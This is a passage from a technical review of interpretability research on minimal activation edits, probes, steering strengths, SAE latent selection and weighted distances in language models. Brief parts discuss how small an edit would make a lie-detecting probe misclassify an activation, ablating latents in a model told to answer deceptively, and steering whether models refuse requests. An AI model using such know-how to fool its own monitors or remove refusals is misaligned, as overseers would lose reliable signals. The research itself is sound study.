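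Adding (4, 0.4), which has length 4.02, turns the plain average into the striped average. The shortest edit that produces the same probe score is (0.08, 0.79), which has length 0.80. It leaves the first coordinate at −1.92, typical of a plain animal, and pushes the second to 0.59, about two standard deviations beyond the striped average. The edited activation therefore doesn't look like an average striped animal's, despite its probe score.

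The shortcut works because the second coordinate has a large weight and Euclidean distance counts equal changes in all coordinates equally, even in one that hardly varies. Other distances count unusual changes as larger.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) had a similar problem in *Concept backpropagation* when they changed a network's inputs to satisfy a probe on a hidden layer. In early experiments on images, the search could satisfy the probe by adding large amounts of faint noise, from which they learned nothing about how the network represented the concept. They fixed this by searching over a compressed code that a second network turned back into an image. Even then, many of the edited handwritten digits looked very different from the originals.

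Hammersborg and Strümke also tested the method on housing data, with a probe for the number of bedrooms per person. In one of the five examples shown, the numerically largest change was an increase of 9.0 in the average number of rooms, compared with 1.6 for bedrooms, even though adding bedrooms or removing occupants would be more obvious. They interpret this as a sign that the network represents rooms and bedrooms together. We can therefore learn something about a network from an edit's side effects, although the faint noise revealed little.

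An edit that changes the probe's prediction without changing the concept is harder to detect in an activation than in an image or a table, because a person can't look at an activation and see whether, for example, the animal now has stripes.

### The least strength that reaches a target

Researchers who steer language models often add a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model writes. They usually choose one multiple, or strength, for all inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, instead calculate the smallest strength that brings a linear probe to a target probability $p_0$ on each input. If the probe's score is $s$ and the edit is $\epsilon\, w / \lVert w \rVert_2$, the strength needed to add a concept is

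$$\epsilon = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - s}{\lVert w \rVert_2}\right).$$

The strength equals the L2 length of the edit, and it is zero if the probe already meets the target. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, the better version of the method reduced the average toxicity score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.18 to 0.09. A fixed-strength method reduced it only to 0.16, but it also used a different direction, so the calculated strength may not explain the whole difference.

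For several concepts, Zhang and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute strengths (an L1 penalty) instead of the length of the combined edit. In the penguin example, adding 2.78 units of the wings direction and subtracting 2.22 units of the flying direction gives the same edit as before, (1, −1.33). The absolute strengths sum to 5, but the edit's length is only 1.67 because the two terms largely cancel. They also set minimum or maximum probabilities instead of exact scores. If adding wings already raises "can fly" past its minimum, the flying direction can get a strength of zero, so the penalty can produce edits that are sparse in concept directions.

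*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for a single concept. It trains linear probes with a penalty on large weights, and tunes that penalty for each model, layer and concept. Gao and colleagues set the target probability at 99.99% to add a concept and 0.01% to remove it.

The length of the smallest edit depends on both the target probability and the penalty used to train the probe. Suppose the probe score is −2 and the weight vector has length 0.5. Reaching the decision boundary takes an edit of length 4, but reaching a predicted probability of 99.99% takes one of length 22.4. If a stronger penalty halved all the weights and the bias, the edit direction and the boundary would stay the same, but reaching 99.99% would take an edit of length 40.8.

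Gao and colleagues tested four datasets with two directions each. Every edited activation reached the probe's target, but the formula guarantees this, so the edit strengths are more informative. The median strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across the eight settings, though one edit in the last of the 26 layers needed a strength of 249. The method edits many layers in turn and makes each edit as small as possible for its own layer, but it does not minimise their total size.

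The text changed less than the probe scores did. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues steered the model's responses to neutral prompts about films, and another language model scored the target sentiment from 1 to 10. The average rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR and 2.14 with another way of estimating the direction. Although a single example proves little, the model responded to steering "towards hate" with a sentence praising diversity and inclusion, even though the edit met the probe target by construction.

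The smallest strength that satisfies a probe may change the output too little or too much. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts steering attempts into those that do too little, succeed or go too far, and finds that the range of effective strengths varies substantially between concepts, prompts and methods. That supports choosing the strength separately for each input, but a probe may not be the right test of whether an edit is strong enough.

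### How large is an edit?

A strength of 249 is hard to interpret by itself because it could be enormous for an activation of length 50 but modest for one of length 5,000. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares edited activations with the originals in three ways.

LEHD is a network that plans a round trip through a set of cities by choosing one city at a time. Researchers trained linear probes to predict from a city's activation whether LEHD would visit it a given number of steps later. They then took the network's second choice for the next city, worked out the route that would follow, and edited the activations of the cities two to five steps ahead on that route. Each edit was the shortest that would raise the probe score by $\alpha$.

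With $\alpha = 5$, the edits shifted LEHD's preference towards its second choice, although the researchers had not edited either of the two cities it was choosing between. Random edits of the same length had no such effect. The sizes of the edits were:

| $\alpha$ | Norm ratio | Cosine similarity | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 |

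The norm ratio is the length of the edited activation divided by the length of the original, and the relative size is the length of the edit divided by that same original length. Cosine similarity measures how far the activation has turned. At $\alpha = 5$, the edit was a quarter as long as the original activation, but the activation became only 6% longer because much of the change was perpendicular to the original activation.

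For any single edit, two of these numbers determine the third. If the norm ratio is $n$, the cosine similarity is $c$ and the relative size is $r$, then

$$r^2 = n^2 + 1 - 2nc.$$

The three measures therefore provide two independent pieces of information, and some made-up edits show what each can miss:

| Edit | Norm ratio | Cosine similarity | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the activation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
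| Turn it by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Add stripes to the average plain animal | 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| The same, with a third coordinate fixed at 20 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.04 |

The norm ratio measures only the change in an activation's length, and cosine similarity measures only the change in its direction. Relative size combines the two without separating them. None of these measures compares the edit with the way activations normally vary. The stripes edit moves one coordinate by four of its standard deviations without changing the activation's length.

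The last row adds a large coordinate that is the same for every animal, like the outlier coordinates in trained transformers. This doesn't change the edit or its effect on the probe, but it makes the edit ten times smaller relative to the activation. A cosine similarity of 0.999 would be poor evidence that such an edit was harmless.

Askari and colleagues used these measures to assess whether the edits had pushed activations outside their natural range. The numbers rule out gross distortion at $\alpha = 5$, and the random edits show that length alone can't explain the effect. But the random and probe directions could still differ in how much activations normally vary along them, or in how strongly later layers respond to them.

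Another of their experiments avoids this problem by changing the map instead of the activations. They moved the cities so that those further along the alternative route were closer together. LEHD's preference again shifted towards that route, while moving the cities in random directions made no meaningful difference.

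## Directions that predict a concept without controlling the output

Whether an edit is minimal depends on the test it has to pass. If the test is a probe, the edit follows a direction that a researcher fitted after the model was trained, and the model's later layers may not use that direction. A direction *predicts* a concept if we can infer the concept's value from an activation's position along it. It *controls* the output if moving the activation along it changes the output as a real change in the concept would. Some directions predict a concept extremely well but give almost no control over the output.

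### Two networks with a known right answer

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) judged probes by both standards in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Doing so requires knowing what the network should output after an edit, so they chose two cases where they could work that out.

The first network is a four-layer transformer with 64 coordinates, which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained to predict sequences of three symbols. The sequences come from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. The model usually stays in the same state from one step to the next, and each state emits its own most likely symbol 85% of the time. Because the state is hidden, the best possible predictor has to maintain a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and calculate its prediction from that. If the belief gives the first state a probability of 1, the predictor should give that state's most likely symbol a 77% chance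 of coming next.

Emneby and colleagues used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols to fit linear probes that recover the belief from the network's final activation. They then picked a new belief, made the pseudoinverse edit that moves the probe's readout to that belief, and compared the network's next prediction with the correct prediction for it. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the two predictions.

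The second network is Llama-2-7B, which they gave 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". The probes predict the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. The output is the expected decade, an average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probability the model gives each one. To test a direction $v$ of length 1, they took two people and gave the first person's activation the second person's value along $v$:

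$$\delta = (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v.$$

If $v$ controls the birth year, the expected decade should move to the second person's. Here the intervention loss is the mean squared distance from that decade.

In both networks they compared three ways of finding directions. Ordinary least squares minimises the probe's squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions by gradient descent on the results of interventions, without fitting a probe.

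### The most accurate probes changed nothing

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
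| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes were the most accurate in both networks but had essentially no effect on the output. On Llama, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probe halved that loss, although it explained only 75% of the variance in birth years on the data used to fit it, compared with 93% for least squares. Even DAS gave only partial control, with a typical error of about 25 years.

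Testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama data, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss barely changed. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe had no effect even though it was still more than ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences.

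The ridge results in the table use the $\lambda$ with the lowest intervention loss. As $\lambda$ grew, probe loss rose steadily, while intervention loss fell and then rose again. On Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so 26° is far closer than chance would explain. Each ridge probe was fitted only to predict, and intervention results were used only to choose among about a dozen probes.

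Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, also tunes the penalty, but by accuracy on held-out data, which would not have caught the failure in the small transformer. (RAPTOR's probes are logistic, though, and the theory behind this recommendation covers only regression on continuous targets.)

### Why the weight goes to quiet directions

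The explanation is an old fact about regression. Describe the activations along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. The probe's weight on each one is then

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda / n},$$

where cov is the covariance between that coordinate and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the coordinate's variance and $n$ is the number of examples. With $\lambda = 0$, dividing by a tiny variance can turn a tiny covariance into an enormous weight.

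Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and the target has a variance of 1. The first coordinate has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. The second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The second accounts for only 1% of the target's variance, compared with 25% for the first, but its weight is 40 times as large:

| Probe | Weights | Shortest edit that raises the readout by 1 | Length |
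|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.25, 10) | (0.0025, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Ridge, $\lambda/n = 1$ | (0.2, 0.001) | (5, 0.025) | 5 |

If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the least-squares edit has almost no effect on the output. Yet it comes from the more accurate probe and is 50 times shorter, so anyone looking for the smallest edit that satisfies a good probe would choose it. Its length is also misleading, because a change of 0.1 is ten standard deviations in a coordinate that hardly varies.

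In sampled data, chance alone can produce the small covariance. With 8,000 people, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no connection to birth year would typically get a weight of about 1.1. On Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had covariances within three standard errors of zero. Sampling error can't be the cause for the small transformer, because its data contain every sequence, and Emneby and colleagues leave the source open. In the small transformer's probe, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 92% of the squared weight.

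The ridge probe gives little weight to the direction in which Llama's activations vary most, even though that direction's variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times that of the best ridge direction, so ridge regression doesn't simply select the directions with the most variance. Several useless directions also don't seem to combine into a useful one. When Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights on Llama, it found nothing that controlled the output. However, those 100 directions account for only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

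The Llama test also covers only small changes along the least-squares direction, because people differ little along it. Swapping their values moves the activation less than a thirteenth as far as the ridge swap does. Changes of this natural size have no effect. A much larger change might have one, but it would produce an activation unlike any the network normally computes.

### Reading a concept and writing it

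The striped-animal example in the previous section had the same problem, because the best probe put its larger weight on the coordinate that hardly varied.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the probe direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern, a distinction from brain imaging. The filter is the best direction for reading the concept, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move, on average, when the concept changes. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the least-squares filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the pattern. The two coincide only when the activations vary equally in all directions.

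Fel and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a direction, using photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background always matched the kind of bird. They trained a classifier on an image model's activations and penalized it for responding to the chosen background direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% with a direction chosen purely for prediction and above 95% with the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had reported a similar result in language models, where difference-of-means probes for true statements were about as accurate as logistic regression but had more influence on the output.

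Probe accuracy still gives some indication of control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a probe direction for capitulation from each of three models, with probe scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Only removing the direction that scored 0.778 changed behaviour, reducing the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the lowest score was statistically significant, so passing a significance test is weak evidence of control. Three models are too few to set a threshold, and there may not be one, since the small transformer's nearly perfect probe controlled nothing.

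### Ranking SAE latents by a discovery score

The same gap affects edits to a few selected SAE latents. Researchers often find the latents "for" a behaviour by checking which ones are more active when it occurs, using, for example, correlations, differences between group averages, or probe coefficients. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares such scores with the effects of editing the latents.

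Their main example is a score called FDFI, which estimates how much each latent contributes to predicting the log-probability of the right answer, allowing for correlations between latents. They compared it with what they call intervention attribution:

$$\alpha = \text{average over prompts of } \; \delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h).$$

Here $\delta(h)$ is a specified edit, such as switching off a latent, and $\nabla F(h)$ is the gradient of the output $F$, the rate at which $F$ changes with each coordinate of the activation. Their product estimates the effect of the edit, and computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt.

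Guo and colleagues used four language models and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and subtraction. In 28 combinations of model and task, they took the latents that FDFI had shortlisted, pushed the activation along each latent's direction and noted which had the largest effect per unit of push. Then they counted how often each score had ranked that latent first:

| Size of push | FDFI score | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
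|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five times that maximum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Picking at random would be right 3.3 times on average, so the discovery score was no better than chance at choosing the most effective latent from its own shortlist. Across the whole shortlist, the median rank correlation between the score and the effect of a small push ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. Attribution's perfect result is unsurprising, because for a small push the attribution and the measured effect are almost the same quantity. Its advantage shrinks with larger pushes, because the gradient at the starting point predicts their effects poorly.

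In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that FDFI ranks first out of 39 changes this to 0.353. Switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raises it to 0.403, with an edit about a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the gap but can't be used to estimate its size.

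Better statistics on ordinary text can't, in general, show whether a direction that predicts a concept also controls the output. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation always have the same value on ordinary prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but editing it alone does nothing. A network that used only the first coordinate would produce the same activations and outputs on every ordinary prompt, so no score calculated from those data could distinguish the two networks. Editing one of the coordinates, or computing the gradient of the output with respect to it, can distinguish them.

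### Which *k* latents should an edit change?

Counting edited latents is informative only if the latents are well chosen. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing 16 latents out of 16,384 in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, switched off each set of latents and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured the relative change in a truth probe's score.

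| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including how active each latent is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both of the two rankings below | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient of the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents best aligned with the probe moved its score more than three times as much as the set in the second row, but flipped half as many answers. They also removed more of the activation, so a smaller edit doesn't explain why they flipped fewer answers. The gradient ranking did badly too, which seems to conflict with Guo's results. One likely reason is that this ranking ignores how active a latent is. Switching off an inactive latent changes nothing, however steep the gradient. Guo's attribution accounts for this by multiplying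 the gradient by the actual edit.

The probe is useful, since the best set in the table came from it. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers. But ranking latents by the angle between their directions and the probe's would be a mistake.

The instruction to "edit the *k* most relevant latents" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which edit and which output the latents are relevant to. If some of the chosen latents do nothing, *k* overstates how many changes the network needed. If the edit fails, another set of the same size might have worked. Adding more latents may not help either. As Tiwari and colleagues switched off more of the latents that ranked highly for both the probe and the gradient, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 latents, then fell to 10% with 126 because the later ones pushed the answer the other way.

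Ranking latents by attribution is an improvement, but not always a large one. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents and switched them off on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations they tested. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was too uncertain to rule out zero. A larger effect also may not be the desired one. The alternative is to search for a set by testing its effect on the output directly, which takes more computation.

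*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tests single latents by strengthening each one on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words associated with its direction become more likely. The test is only partial, but it takes little compute. Latents that respond to a recognisable kind of input rarely pass. One that responds to the word "primary" had almost no effect when strengthened moderately, and made the model repeat "school" when strengthened further. Discarding the latents that failed the test made steering two to three times as effective.

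### How far an activation has to turn

Another approach tests directions without concept labels. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that small changes to an activation have little effect on the output, but that moving towards another real activation changes the output after a shorter distance than moving in a random direction. If networks suppress small disturbances but respond to changes in concepts, an output change at a short distance could identify the directions they use.

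*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures this with the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle an activation must rotate before the response near the end of the network passes a threshold. This rotation is a minimal edit that only requires a large enough downstream change of any kind.

Preliminary experiments from the same project compared concept directions, SAE directions and random directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. For the first concept direction, the researchers took the difference between the average activations on 30 prompts in English and 30 matching prompts in Mandarin. They did the same for Python and Haskell code, and for male and female. The SAE directions belonged to latents that were strongly active on the prompt, and the random directions were differences between activations on unrelated texts. The researchers rotated each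 activation at an early layer toward one of these directions, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

The difference-of-means directions produced a response at much smaller angles than the others. SAE directions behaved much like random ones in most cases. The pattern held when the researchers added the direction without keeping the activation's length fixed, and when they measured the change in the model's word probabilities instead. In Qwen3, a turn of about 20° towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output Mandarin. Even at this smaller angle, the edit is about 35% as long as the activation.

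The comparison may be unfair to SAEs. Switching from English to Mandarin changes many things at once, while a single latent may represent something much narrower. Strengthening a latent that is already active may also be the wrong edit. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey (2024) that switching off a latent affected performance far more than doubling its value. The researchers also tried latents that are active on Mandarin text and got similar results, which partly answers this objection. The choice of SAE matters too, since *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had more influence on the output.

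*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, a later study of six models, reports that difference-of-means directions also produced stronger responses than mixtures of them. This makes it less likely that any direction built from such differences would produce an equally strong response. But an early response doesn't show that the output changed as intended, and a direction with a late response may still be useful for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

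### When the readout is the target

A probe edit can still be appropriate if the aim is to change what someone can read from an activation, regardless of how the network's output changes. A hospital might want to share activations from which nobody can infer a patient's sex. A company that uses a probe to detect lies might want to know how small a change to an activation would make the probe misclassify it.

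Fel and colleagues distinguish the concepts a model expresses, in its output or its activations, from those it relies on. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. Changing a probe's score for gender can therefore require a different edit from changing the decision. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features responsible for a probe's score were mostly not the ones that drove the generated text.

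Even so, an edit that changes one probe's classification may not change another's. The shortest edit in the stripes example moved the average plain animal from (−2, −0.2) to (−1.92, 0.59), and the probe classified it as striped. A second probe that used the difference of means, (4, 0.4), as its direction would give the edited point a score of −7.4 and still classify it as plain.

Removing a direction from every activation has the same weakness. If we remove the probe direction (1, 10), the striped and plain averages still differ by (3.92, −0.39), or about two standard deviations, so a newly trained probe could distinguish the two groups. Removing the difference of means makes the averages identical, so a linear probe can no longer detect the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a case in which removing a probe direction affected a model's behaviour without erasing the information the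 probe had been trained to detect. Fel and colleagues add that a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover a concept even when no linear probe can, because the two groups can have the same average but vary in different ways.

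## Distances that weight some directions more than others

The shortest edit in the stripes example changed a coordinate that hardly varies, because Euclidean distance counts a change of 0.5 the same in every coordinate. A weighted distance can count some changes as larger than others. Which edit is smallest then depends on the weights, and two reasonable sets of weights can give opposite answers.

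### One formula, three answers

A weighted distance measures the squared size of an edit $\delta$ as $\delta^\top M \delta$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero edit a positive size. If $M$ is diagonal, this is a weighted sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. If $M = I$, it is squared Euclidean length.

We want the smallest edit that satisfies $q \cdot \delta = \rho$, where $q$ is a probe direction and $\rho$ is the desired change in its score. At the minimum, the gradient of the size, $2M\delta$, must be a multiple of the gradient of the condition, which is $q$. So $\delta$ is a multiple of $M^{-1}q$, and the condition fixes the multiple:

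$$\delta = \frac{\rho \, M^{-1} q}{q^\top M^{-1} q}.$$

No valid edit is smaller than $\delta$. Any other valid edit has the form $\delta + \epsilon$, with $q \cdot \epsilon = 0$, and its squared size is $\delta^\top M \delta + 2\epsilon^\top M \delta + \epsilon^\top M \epsilon$. The middle term is zero because $M\delta$ is a multiple of $q$, and the last term is positive. With $M = I$, the formula for $\delta$ reduces to the L2 edit from earlier.

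Once the probe and the target are fixed, choosing $M$ is the same as choosing what "minimal" means. Take $q = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 1$, and suppose the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, so that their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Setting $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ gives Mahalanobis distance, which measures each change relative to how much the activations normally vary in that direction. Setting $M = \Sigma$ does the reverse. Here are the three smallest edits, with the size of each under all three measures:

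| Measure minimised | Edit | Euclidean size | Mahalanobis size | Size weighted by Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ($M = I$) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Mahalanobis ($M = \Sigma^{-1}$) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.45 | 1.61 |
| Weighted by Σ ($M = \Sigma$) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

All three edits raise the probe score by exactly 1. The Mahalanobis edit mostly changes the coordinate that varies more, while the Σ-weighted edit mostly changes the one that varies less.

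### Plausible edits and edits with few side effects

Mahalanobis distance is useful when the edited activation should look like one the network might have produced. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.8 is 0.4 standard deviations in the first and 0.8 in the second. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) uses this distance to measure how far a language model's activation lies from the average of activations that comply with a policy. It computes the distance by whitening, which means describing the activation along its principal directions and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Euclidean length in the whitened coordinates equals Mahalanobis distance in the original ones.

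A small Mahalanobis edit can still produce an implausible activation, because the distance measures how unusual the change is and ignores the starting activation. If an activation is already three standard deviations above average in the first coordinate, adding 0.8 takes it further out. Minimising the distance between the edited activation and the overall average instead would give every input with the same target score the same edited activation, erasing everything particular to the input.

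Weighting by $\Sigma$ suits someone who wants to leave other concepts alone. Suppose the network reads other concepts along various directions $f$. An edit changes each readout by $f \cdot \delta$, and the average squared change is

$$\text{average of } (f \cdot \delta)^2 = \delta^\top \, \text{average}(f f^\top) \, \delta.$$

If many concept directions lie close to the directions in which activations vary most, $\Sigma$ is a reasonable substitute for the average of $ff^\top$, and changes along those directions should count as larger.

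With an ordinary probe, this second choice can fail badly because it favours directions in which the activations hardly vary. In the stripes example, the probe direction was (1, 10) and the variances were 4 and 0.04. The shortest Euclidean edit was (0.08, 0.79), and the smallest Σ-weighted edit is (0.001, 0.80), which relies even more on the low-variance second coordinate. The least-squares probes of Emneby and colleagues relied on such directions, and editing along them did nothing. An edit that does nothing also has no side effects, so a low collateral score is a good result only if the edit changes the behaviour it was meant to change.

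### COAST: a fixed length and a collateral score

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change in the readouts of concepts other than the target. Nobody has a complete list of those concepts, so they use the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations $h$, which is the average of $hh^\top$. They also considered using SAE directions, weighted by how strongly each latent is active on ordinary text, but that would require a good SAE for every layer and would ignore the fact that some latents tend to be active together.

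Unlike the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this matrix doesn't subtract the average activation $\mu$, so it equals $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$. A coordinate that is 20 for every input has a variance of 0 and a second moment of 400. Changing it would add nothing to a distance based on the covariance matrix, but with the second-moment matrix it would be one of the coordinates where a change adds the most. That seems right for outlier coordinates in transformers, like the ones Macocco and colleagues found in Pythia-12B.

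The method, COAST, also keeps the activation's length fixed. With the activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ both scaled to length 1, it looks for the new activation $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \; (x - h)^\top S \, (x - h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1, \; d \cdot x = \alpha,$$

where $S$ is the second-moment matrix and $\alpha$ is the desired cosine similarity with $d$. The closed formula no longer applies, because the points that meet both conditions form a curved set, like a circle of latitude around the pole $d$. COAST first rotates $h$ straight towards $d$ until it reaches the right latitude, then moves along the latitude in whatever direction lowers the collateral score. If $S$ weights all directions equally, the first step already gives the best answer. That first step alone is a known method called Slerp.

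For example, let $h = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $d = (0, 0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, with weights of 4, 1 and 1. Slerp gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), with a collateral score of 0.443. The best point is about (0.55, 0.58, 0.6), with a score of 0.418. The required movement along $d$ contributes 0.36 to both scores, so a better point could reduce only the remaining 0.083 of slerp's score.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered whether the models refused requests and measured accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the collateral score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. But the edits differed in strength. Stronger edits would score higher on almost any measure of size and also do more harm, so plain Euclidean length might have correlated with accuracy nearly as well.

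At the same steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than ActAdd, which adds a multiple of the direction without controlling the activation's length. The comparison with Slerp is more informative about the weights, since Slerp also keeps the length fixed:

| Model | Average accuracy, Slerp | Average accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
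| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

These averages cover a range of steering strengths. The largest difference is a third of a percentage point, on benchmarks with about 100 questions each. Steering success was also similar, with COAST ahead by 2.1 points on the smaller Llama model and behind by 0.7 on Qwen. Most of the improvement over ActAdd therefore seems to come from fixing the length, and very little from weighting the directions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when the weights are nearly equal, COAST's search sometimes overshoots the best point, and that smaller steps would fix this.

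### FishBack: measuring the edit at the output

Both $\Sigma$ and the second-moment matrix describe the activations a network produces, without regard to what the later layers do with them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, instead measure an edit by how much it changes the model's prediction of the next token. Their measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small edit,

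$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \, \delta^\top G \, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

The Jacobian $J$ contains the rate at which each coordinate of the final layer changes with each coordinate of the edited activation. $H$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens' output directions, with each token weighted by its current probability.

If only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of ½, and their output directions differ by $u$, then $H = \tfrac14 uu^\top$. Moving the final activation along $u$ changes the prediction, while moving it at right angles to $u$ adds nothing to the squared distance. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, the squared distance for the same small movement along $u$ would be about a twenty-fifth as large. This weighting therefore depends on the input text, unlike the others. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) had already used this geometry for steering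 at the final layer, where no Jacobian is needed.

The smallest edit again follows the general formula:

$$\delta = \frac{\rho \, G^{+} q}{q^\top G^{+} q}, \qquad q = J^\top \beta.$$

Some directions have no effect on the output, so $G$ has no ordinary inverse and FishBack uses the pseudoinverse $G^+$ instead. The vector $\beta$ is a concept direction at the final layer, and multiplying it by $J^\top$ gives the direction at the edited layer that raises the concept's score fastest. If the later layers don't use a coordinate, the corresponding column of $J$ is zero, so the coordinate's entry in $q$ is also zero, however well it predicts the concept. FishBack therefore avoids the failure that Emneby and colleagues found.

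In GPT-2 Small, $G$ was far from a multiple of the identity, which would weight all directions equally, as Euclidean distance does. Its effective rank, a rough count of the directions that matter, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer.

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to verbs, such as "run" to "runs" and "run" to "running". For each piece of text, they steered the model until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability shared by the two forms, then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. Because the formula holds only for small edits, FishBack takes many small steps and updates the direction as it goes. The median ratios of another method's off-target divergence to FishBack's were:

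| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same procedure with Euclidean distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Adding a difference of means (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| The best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

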